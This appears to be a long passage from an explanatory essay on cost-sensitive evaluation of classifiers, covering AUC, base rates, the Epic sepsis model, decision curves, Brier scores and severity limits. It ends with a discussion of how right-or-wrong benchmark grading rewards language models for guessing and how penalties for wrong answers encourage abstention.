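Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, since many users have never heard of ROC curves, and a threshold that is best on one set of data may not be best on the next. They assume instead that someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that every division of the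 total cost between the two errors is equally likely. The expected loss is then

2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC) + [b² + (1 − b)²] / 2

The weights on the costs are now the same for every model, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss.

Flach and colleagues answer the charge of incoherence mathematically, but they describe a strange user, who chooses thresholds without regard to the costs. If 1% of cases are positive, the expected loss is 0.490 for a perfect ranking and 0.510 for the worst possible one, so nearly all of the loss comes from choosing thresholds at random. In their version that counts both classes equally, the loss ranges from 0.25 for a perfect ranking, still because of bad thresholds, to 0.75 for the worst.

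They also point out that H is closely related to an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are at least as arbitrary as equal ones. Hand admits that his default is arbitrary and tells researchers who know more about how serious each error is to use their own weights. This advice is important when a miss is far more serious than a false alarm, because H's default weights peak where the two errors are equally serious. They give only about 0.03% of the total to the possibility that a miss is at least 100 times as serious as a false alarm, while the equal weights used in the reply give it about 1%.

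Both sides agree that AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. A developer may need that measure early on, before anyone has decided how to use the model. A tester who knows that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm can calculate the expected cost at the threshold she plans to use, without settling the debate over AUC. If she knows only a range for the costs, she can use methods such as decision curves, which compare models across thresholds.

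### How the base rate changes the scores

Suppose models A and B keep the same true and false positive rates while the condition becomes rarer. Each model's AUC stays the same, because AUC compares positive cases with negative ones regardless of how many there are of each, but F1 and expected cost change. In this table, a miss still costs 100 and the costs are per 10,000 cases.

| Base rate | F1 of A | F1 of B | Cost of A | Cost of B | B is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
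|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 6,020 | 1,290 | 5.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.058 | 620 | 393 | 54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 80 | 303 | 545 |

When one case in 10,000 is positive, model A becomes the one with the lower total cost, because positives are so rare that B's extra false alarms add more cost than its extra detections save. Using no model would have a total cost of 100, and B's is higher. A model with high recall and high AUC may therefore not be worth using on a rare condition.

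*A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) groups all events with a frequency below 1% as "extremely rare". About 41% of the naturally rare data sets in the survey fall into this group. But as the frequency drops from one in 100 to one in a million, the cost ratio at which B becomes better than A rises 10,000-fold, so A can be the better choice for one "extremely rare" problem and B for another.

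Developers often test on a set with extra positive cases, which makes recall easier to measure but inflates precision. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, B's precision would be 97%, compared with 24% at a base rate of 1%. The model's probabilities have the same problem if the training data had too many positive cases. Elkan gives a correction that works if the base rate is the only thing that changed. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), it is

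new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

where b is the old base rate and b′ is the new one. If a model trained on equal numbers reports a probability of 90%, the odds are 9. At a base rate of 1%, they fall to 9/99, which is a probability of only 8%.

### Do common metrics fail when events are very rare?

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, claims that accuracy, F1, AUC and several other metrics break down as events become rarer. He argues that F1 pushes the best threshold toward 0 or 1, so that the system always or never raises an alarm, and that AUC loses its ability to distinguish between models. He proposes a replacement,

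true positive rate / [α × false positive rate + (1 − α)]

where the institution picks α, a number between 0 and 1, to reflect how much it minds false alarms. The base rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the best threshold on the model's scores shouldn't change with it.

In his simulations, the threshold that maximized F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as the base rate fell from one in 100 to one in a million. It also rose in real consumer loan data when he removed defaults from the test set to make them rarer. When one loan in 1,000 defaulted, the threshold was often above 0.70, a cutoff he considers implausible for screening borrowers.

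Much of this drift comes from not correcting the scores for the lower default rate. The model learned from data in which 6.6% of borrowers defaulted, and Nikolopoulos kept its predictions fixed as he removed defaults. By Elkan's formula, a predicted 70% chance of default at a base rate of 6.6% becomes about 3% at a base rate of 0.1%. At that lower rate, the seemingly very high threshold of 70% therefore flags anyone with at least about a 3% chance of default.

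His results for AUC are harder to explain. A model's AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, yet he reports that it drifts toward 1 as events become rarer. Each simulated sample had only 20 positive cases, so chance could explain widely scattered values but not a steady trend. He also reports drift in the best threshold for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right. Yet he says elsewhere in the paper that this metric is stable in theory.

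Nikolopoulos acknowledges that if the costs of errors are fixed, a system should raise fewer alarms as events become rarer. He defends a constant threshold by assuming that the cost of a miss grows in proportion to 1/b, so an event ten times rarer is ten times as costly to miss. His whole proposal depends on this assumption, which he supports with examples, such as a regulator who pays special attention to a default in a supposedly safe portfolio, but not with measurements.

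Rarity by itself doesn't usually raise the cost of an event, though some rare events are worse than common ones and people may be less prepared for them. If a bank loses $1,000 on a missed fraud when one payment in 100 is fraudulent, the premise implies that it would lose $10 million on the same fraud when one payment in a million is. Hand had already criticized setting costs in inverse proportion to class size, for the same reason he criticized equal costs. A developer who believes a particular rare event is catastrophic can put its actual cost into the matrix.

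A constant threshold can produce many false alarms when events are rare. In one of the simulations, with α = 0.5, the average recommended threshold was 0.391. Under the paper's specified distributions, this threshold catches about 91% of events and flags about 8% of non-events. At a base rate of one in a million, it would raise about 86,000 false alarms for every event it caught. In another example, Nikolopoulos sets α to treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm and gets a threshold of about 1%, whereas Elkan's formula gives 1/21, or 4.8%, for the same ratio.

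He is right that nobody should compare F1 scores across problems with different base rates or assume that a threshold tuned at one rate will work at another. The new metric doesn't fix the shortage of positive cases, though. With 20 positive cases and a true recall of 90%, the measured recall has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, and that uncertainty carries over to any metric calculated from it.

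### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US company that makes electronic health record software, built a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial by Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), puts the in-hospital death rate from sepsis at 12.5% to 15%, so a missed case can be fatal.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552, or about 7%, involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

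Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap comes from what each side counted as a correct prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but defines sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Becker's Hospital Review adds that the Michigan team excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened. Including these scores can raise the AUC, because patients being treated for sepsis are easy to recognize, but a warning at that point doesn't help anyone treat them sooner.

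When set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of its alerts, 843 were correct and 6,128 were false, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Its accuracy was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have scored 93%. This comparison is of little use in deciding whether hospitals should use the model, because missed cases and false alerts have such different consequences.

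If every correct alert led to better care, the model would be better than no model as long as catching one case did more good than about 7 false alarms (6,128/843) did harm. But doctors had often already noticed the sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. If the other 6,788 alerts added nothing, there were about 37 useless alerts for each useful one.

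Thirty-seven quick checks could still be worthwhile for a fair chance of saving a life, but the study used past records and couldn't show how often an earlier alert would have changed the outcome. A fixed cost matrix also leaves out alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. If each false alarm makes nurses slightly less likely to respond to the next alert, the harm it does depends on how many false alarms they have already received.

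## Evaluating when costs are uncertain or disputed

Elkan's threshold formula needs only the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, but often even that ratio is unknown. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, states that the gains and losses from decisions are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. They also differ from person to person. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* describes how surgeons must decide before a prostate operation whether to remove the seminal vesicles too. Preserving the tips helps protect continence, but if the cancer has already spread there, it may come back. Two patients with the same predicted risk can reasonably want different operations, and neither could easily say how many years of incontinence are as bad as one recurrence.

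Researchers may want to leave judgments about costs to users, which is a good reason to publish results that users can combine with their own costs. Publishing accuracy doesn't do this, because accuracy already assumes that all errors cost the same. A user who disagrees can't undo that assumption, because she can't work out from an accuracy of 97% how many of the errors were misses.

Users also have to settle the question eventually. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out that a model that puts a patient's cancer risk at 40% doesn't help anyone decide on a biopsy if nobody can tell whether that risk is high enough to justify one.

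### Cost curves

Chris Drummond and Robert Holte proposed plotting a model's expected cost against the relative cost of the two errors, so that each reader can look up her own costs. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, describe a version of this cost curve in which the two costs always add up to 2. If C is the false alarm's share of the total, a false alarm costs 2C, a miss costs 2(1 − C), and

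expected cost = 2(1 − C) × (misses / all cases) + 2C × (false alarms / all cases)

If a model only answers yes or no, its error cost plotted against C is a straight line, where C is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. In 10,000 cases, model A from the previous section had 60 misses and 20 false alarms, and model B had 10 misses and 290 false alarms. Their lines cross at C = 0.156, where a miss is as bad as 5.4 false alarms. If we add lines for flagging every case and flagging none, the lowest line at any C shows which option has the lowest cost.

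| A miss is as bad as | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 false alarms | Flag nothing |
| 0.5 to 5.4 false alarms | Model A |
| 5.4 to 961 false alarms | Model B |
| More than 961 false alarms | Flag everything |

If some doctors at a hospital think a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and others think it is as bad as 500, B is the right choice for all of them, so they don't need to agree on the ratio. Drummond and Holte's original version also combines the base rate with the costs on the horizontal axis, so it can show what happens if the condition is rarer than expected.

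A model that gives probabilities needs a threshold at every point on the curve. Drummond and Holte used the best threshold at each point, which Millard and colleagues consider optimistic because users may not be able to find it. A Brier curve instead treats the model's probabilities as accurate and uses Elkan's threshold. The gap between the two curves shows how much cost the developer could remove by improving calibration alone. AUC can't show this. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, dividing all of a model's predictions by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a man whose risk is 40% is then told it is 4% and may turn down a biopsy he needs.

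### Decision curves and net benefit

Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit at a range of thresholds. If t is the threshold and n the number of patients, then

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold also sets how much one type of error counts relative to the other. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. She accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so she counts the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

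Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with a suspicious blood test, 10% of whom have a dangerous prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 cancers and leads to biopsies for 90 healthy or low-risk men. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.090 × 1/9 = 0.030. That is as good as finding three dangerous cancers per 100 men without any unnecessary biopsies.

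| Threshold | A missed cancer is as bad as | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 unnecessary biopsies | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 unnecessary biopsies | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 unnecessary biopsies | 0.018 | −0.125 |

Giving nobody a biopsy always has a net benefit of 0. The test is therefore the best of the three options for anyone with a threshold between about 7% and 31%. For a man with a lower threshold, the best option is a biopsy without the test.

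Researchers still have to choose which thresholds to plot. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk of dangerous prostate cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* (2026) uses thresholds from 1% to 30% for further tests after a mammogram. At 1%, a missed cancer counts as much as 99 unnecessary follow-ups, and at 30% it counts as much as 2.3.

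Vickers and colleagues also advise choosing the option with the highest net benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They say someone rushing home should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35. This is sensible if the averages are the best available estimates. But a decision curve, like any average over test cases, gives no weight to errors that weren't in the sample.

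### When users with different costs share a model

Millard and colleagues prove that decision curves and Brier curves favor the same model at any single threshold. The two kinds of curve can disagree when a buyer has to choose one model for people with different thresholds.

Suppose half the users of models A and B have a threshold of 5%, so a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, and the other half have a threshold of 25%, so a miss is as bad as three. In 10,000 cases, B has 50 fewer misses and 270 more false alarms than A. The first group should prefer B and the second group A.

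Net benefit counts a miss as 1 unit for both groups. B is better by 50 − 270/19 = 36 units for the first group and worse by 270/3 − 50 = 40 for the second, so A is narrowly better overall. In the cost curve's units, a miss counts as 1.9 and a false alarm as 0.1 for the first group, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 for the second. B is then better by 95 − 27 = 68 units for the first group and worse by 135 − 75 = 60 for the second, so B is better overall.

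The two calculations make different assumptions about why the groups disagree. Net benefit assumes a miss is equally bad for both, and that the second group minds false alarms more. The cost curve assumes the second group also minds misses less. Millard and colleagues argue that neither assumption is true in general. In prostate screening, for example, an older man has fewer years to lose from a missed cancer and a higher risk of complications from a biopsy. Both harms change with age, but not necessarily at the rates the cost curve assumes. The buyer therefore has to compare harm to one person with harm to another, even if each person knows exactly what ratio is right for himself.

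### Scoring rules as averages over costs

Researchers who want a single number can average a model's performance over many possible costs. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, does this even though its formula contains no costs. It is the mean squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the case is positive and 0 if it is negative. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a probability of 0.3 to a positive case scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 on that case. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

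*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains the connection with costs, which goes back to a 1966 result. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c. By Elkan's formula, the user should flag any case whose probability of being positive is at least c. Her regret is how much more her decisions cost than perfect decisions would.

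Take the positive case with a probability of 0.3. Users whose c is 0.3 or less will flag it and lose nothing. Users with a higher c will miss it and lose 1 − c. If users are spread evenly over all values of c from 0 to 1, their average regret is

∫ (1 − c) dc, from c = 0.3 to c = 1, which equals 0.7² / 2 = 0.245

This is half the squared error. A negative case with a probability of s works the same way, with an average regret of s²/2, so the Brier score is exactly twice the average regret. The paper's main text leaves out this factor of two, which the proof in its appendix includes, but the omission doesn't change which model scores better.

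Log loss, another proper scoring rule, spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. It therefore gives ratios between 10 and 100 as much weight as those between 1 and 10, which makes it more sensitive to poor performance when one error is far worse than the other.

An average over all possible error costs includes many that no user faces. In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers criticized the Brier score for this reason, and Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulated data, in which 20% of patients had the disease. A highly specific test, which rarely raised false alarms, had a Brier score of 0.14, while a highly sensitive one, which rarely missed a case, scored much worse, at 0.41. But for doctors who would act once the risk of disease reached 5%, the sensitive test had the higher net benefit, 0.17 against 0.10.

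Flores and colleagues' solution is to average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. Let y be the outcome and s the model's probability, and let clip(x) raise any number below a to a and lower any number above b to b. The average regret is then

[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / [2(b − a)]

If users' thresholds for acting range from 5% to 20%, all of them would act whether a model gave a patient a probability of 30% or 90%, so the difference between those predictions doesn't matter. The ordinary Brier score would still be very different for each. On the simulated data, the sensitive test had a better bounded Brier score than the specific one (0.12 against 0.18, where lower is better).

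They also tried it on a real disagreement about when to prescribe tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer. Different authorities recommend starting at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four models that predict this risk. One, which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, it had about 18% less regret than the others. This shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking, but it is not strong evidence for using that model, because all four models were weak, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61, and the comparison has no margins of error.

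The bounded score becomes hard to use when a miss is extremely harmful. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the right threshold is about one in a million. To check whether the model's probabilities are accurate at that level, a tester would need several million cases that the model rated about that likely.

Few machine learning researchers report scores of this kind. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record which metrics they used. Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15%. A second language model gave similar results, but the researchers checked only a handful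 of papers themselves, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gaps between metrics. Some researchers may have had good reason to use accuracy, since those who compare learning methods in general have no particular user to ask about costs. Decision curves are much more popular in medicine. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a search of the medical database PubMed found more than 3,400 results for the term in 2022 alone.

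### How wrong the costs can be

A tester might worry that badly estimated costs are worse than none. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, tested this with simulations. They expressed the value of each outcome as a utility, where higher is better, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. For each simulated problem, they did the following:

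1. Draw a true set of utilities at random.
2. Add random errors to it, to imitate a careless estimate.
3. Draw a base rate and two classifiers, each of which gets at least half of the positive and half of the negative cases right.
4. Check whether the careless estimate, or a standard metric, ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order.

The researchers repeated this a million times. Ranking by accuracy got 8.7% of the pairs wrong, the best result for any standard metric they compared, including F1 and precision. Ranking by utilities with a typical error of 0.1 got only 4% wrong. The careless estimates beat the standard metrics until their typical error reached about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on how the researchers drew the true utilities, and on a scale from 0 to 1 an error of 0.25 means knowing almost nothing about the true values.

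These results are encouraging for ordinary problems, but the simulations rarely include very unequal costs. If a miss costs 1 unit and a false alarm costs 0.01, a tester who overestimates the cost of a false alarm by 0.1 will think a miss is as bad as about nine false alarms instead of 100. Her estimate is still closer than accuracy, which assumes a ratio of one, but it could easily lead her to pick the wrong model. For rare and very costly errors, she needs to get the order of magnitude of the ratio right, and a small error on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee that.

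### Asking people for costs

People find it hard to say in numbers how bad a missed cancer is, so it helps to ask about decisions instead. If a man would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower one, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains. Experts can seldom give an exact ratio, but Flores and colleagues cite earlier work that found they can often give plausible limits. An interviewer can ask for a threshold so low that the treatment would do more harm than good, then for one so high that no patient would wait that long.

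Measurements can sometimes replace part of the judgment about costs. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the two are equally harmful, patients should take the drug when their risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because above that level the drug prevents more heart attacks than it causes side effects. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. A doctor who can't say how bad a false alarm is may still be able to say whether a stroke is about as bad as a heart attack.

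Experts' answers can be wrong, and they apply only to the situation the expert had in mind. A threshold chosen for a safe biopsy doesn't apply to a dangerous one. An expert may also consider only the immediate result of an error. Dyrland and colleagues give the example of a factory that puts the wrong component in a device. The component doesn't always break the device, and not every customer whose device breaks asks for a refund, so the cost of the mistake is an average over its possible outcomes.

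### Severity classes

Aviation regulators' guidance for large aircraft in the US and Europe sorts failures by severity and sets a maximum rate for each class, rather than putting a price on each accident.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
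| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Engineers who use this table only have to agree on the class of each failure, which is usually easier than deciding how many injuries are as bad as a crash. The limits still imply rough weights. If every class reached its limit and contributed equally to the expected harm, a catastrophic failure would be 10,000 times as bad as a major one.

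A developer could similarly set two limits for a photo app, allowing ordinary mislabels on one photo in 20 and deeply offensive labels on one in 10 million. By the rule of three, she would need to test 30 million photos without finding an offensive label to show that the app meets the second limit.

The classes give a developer a strong incentive to argue for the lower one, because an error just below a boundary is allowed to happen 100 times as often as one just above it. The limits also apply to each kind of failure separately, so the total rate depends on how many kinds there are. Regulators arrived at one in a billion by allowing one catastrophic accident from system failures in 10 million hours and assuming that an aircraft has about 100 ways to cause one. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. If it had 10,000 ways to cause a catastrophe, each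 just within the limit, the total rate would be 100 times what the regulators intended.

### Keeping the costs uncertain

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them, instead of pursuing a fixed objective. With this approach, the developer of a photo app doesn't have to set a cost for each of millions of possible confusions. The app starts with a range of possible costs and can ask people about the ones that matter most.

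The uncertainty should change what the app does even before anyone answers. Suppose a correct label is worth 1 unit and a wrong one probably costs 1 unit, but there is a 1% chance that the mistake is deeply offensive and costs 100,000. The expected cost of the mistake is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100,000, or about 1,001 units. If the app used only the most likely cost, it would show the label whenever the probability that it was correct exceeded 50%. With the expected cost, that threshold would rise to about 99.9%, and below it the app would leave the photo unlabeled or ask.

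Dyrland and colleagues show that a tester can handle uncertain costs by averaging the possible cost matrices, weighted by their probabilities. If she has as much reason to think a miss is worse as to think a false alarm is worse, the average gives both errors the same cost, and accuracy is the right metric. This is probably the best theoretical defense of accuracy, but people usually have some reason to think one error is worse. A doctor, for example, may know that missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm without knowing how much worse.

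The average also depends on which error is used as the unit. Suppose a miss is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the tester knows how bad a false alarm is but is unsure about the miss, a miss is on average as bad as 505 false alarms. If she knows how bad a miss is but is unsure about the false alarm, a false alarm is on average 0.0505 times as bad as a miss, which makes a miss only about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 0.2% in the first case and 4.8% in the second.

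The result also depends heavily on the probabilities she gives to extreme costs. In the photo example, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected cost of the mistake from about 1,001 units to 101.

### Who decides, and for whom

These methods don't remove the need for judgment, but they require different judgments.

| Method | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Cost curve or decision curve | Which part of the curve applies to the users |
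| Ordinary Brier score | Whether it is acceptable to weight all values of c equally |
| Bounded Brier score | The lowest and highest plausible thresholds |
| Average of several cost matrices | How likely each one is, and in what units to compare them |
| Severity classes | The class of each error and the highest acceptable rate |
| A system that asks about costs | Whom it should ask, and what to do when they disagree |

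These decisions are easiest to justify when the person making them also bears the consequences. A man considering a biopsy is the one who would suffer from the needle or from an untreated cancer. In Austin, the worst harm from a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus would have fallen on the children boarding it, rather than on the company or its passengers. Even Elkan's corrected loan matrix counts only the bank's money and omits the harm to applicants who are refused loans they would have repaid.

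Adding the missing harms to the matrix helps, but the total can hide who bears them. If a product benefits each of a million users by 1 unit and harms one bystander by 500,000 units, the total is a gain of 500,000 units. A tester can calculate the expected cost for each group separately, which keeps the bystander's loss visible. Someone then has to decide whether the users' gain justifies that loss, a question of fairness that cost estimates cannot settle.

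Some people reject the idea that enough small benefits can make up for a death. They might want a lexical rule, which compares systems on grave harms first and considers lesser harms only to break a tie. Taken literally, this rule is impractical. If one system kills someone in 1.0 of every 10 million cases and another in 1.1, the rule picks the first, even if the second is far better in every other way. A tester would also need roughly eight billion cases for each system to measure such a small difference reliably.

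A limit on the rate of grave harm is more workable. If the limit is two deaths per 10 million cases, both systems pass, and the tester can choose between them by expected cost. The limit prevents a developer from offsetting a high death rate with convenience, which is what supporters of a lexical rule mainly want. But it treats all rates below the limit as equally acceptable, and whoever sets it has decided that a stricter limit isn't worth the drawbacks.

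Developers may also pick whichever weights make their own product look best. The developer of model A could claim that a miss is as bad as five false alarms, and the developer of model B that it is as bad as six. Both numbers sound reasonable, and each favors the developer's own model. Developers can also choose a favorable range of thresholds to report, because model B always has the higher net benefit below 15% and model A always does above 16%.

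A developer who has to report a standard metric such as accuracy can't adjust its weights to favor her model. This requirement doesn't help much if she can choose among several standard metrics, since model A wins on accuracy and F1 and model B wins on recall. It is better for the users, or a regulator who represents everyone affected, to set the costs or the range of costs before the test. The developer should also publish how many errors of each kind the test found, so that people who disagree with the weights can recalculate the result with their own.

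## What right-or-wrong grading hides in language models and agents

People who test language models often mark each answer right or wrong and report the share of right answers. This records less than a hospital can when it tests a sepsis alarm, since the hospital can at least count misses and false alarms separately. Under right-or-wrong grading, a confident falsehood counts the same as "I don't know", and a dangerous mistake counts the same as a trivial one. An agent, which takes actions as well as writing text, can get the same mark for completing a task whether or not it destroys something along the way.

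### Why guessing raises the score

Suppose a test includes a question about a stranger's birthday, and the model has no information about the date. A right answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero. Guessing a date gives an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer gives zero. More generally, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever p is above zero.

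Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best-scoring answer, whatever the model believes about the question. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the result matters because so many tests are graded this way. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

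Models will keep getting questions they can't answer. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but the developer then gives up the points from lucky guesses.

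OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect with results from two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. SimpleQA is meant to be judged on both numbers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly while minimizing wrong answers. But leaderboards that show only one number usually show accuracy.

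This is good evidence that accuracy scores can hide errors, but weaker evidence that they cause them. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its lower score, so at least one developer could resist the incentive to maximize accuracy. Nobody has measured how many false answers would disappear if leaderboard scoring changed.

### Confidence targets

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. They call this a confidence target. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

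If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

and the left side simplifies to p − t. The model should therefore answer exactly when p is greater than t. This is the same reasoning as for the optimal alarm threshold, with "answer" in place of "flag".

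| Confidence target t | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives the correct value of 3.

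With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the SimpleQA results above give gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04 and o4-mini a score of 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51. The ranking by accuracy reverses once the penalty exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer (0.02/0.49). A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, higher than both models.

### What models do when they know the penalty

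Penalizing a model for guessing is a little unfair if its instructions don't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison of GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, and o4-mini with and without scoring instructions. Without them, GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and o4-mini 20.6%. When the instructions said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

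The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 6, so fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses was correct. It had evidently been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, yet abstaining had lowered its ordinary accuracy score.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Subtracting the published score with a penalty of 1 from the score with a penalty of 0 gives the share of wrong answers.

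| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones it lost. The trade was least favorable for Gemini, but the check was still worthwhile if a wrong answer did slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer did good.

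When the question stated the penalty for errors, the models with the check outscored those without it at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds because Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the instructions stated the penalty. They were too confident and would have scored higher by never answering.

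### Training models to abstain

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried to improve these decisions in an open model, Qwen3-14B. They used the scoring rule above, rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Their main results average over two confidence targets, 0.65 and 0.85.

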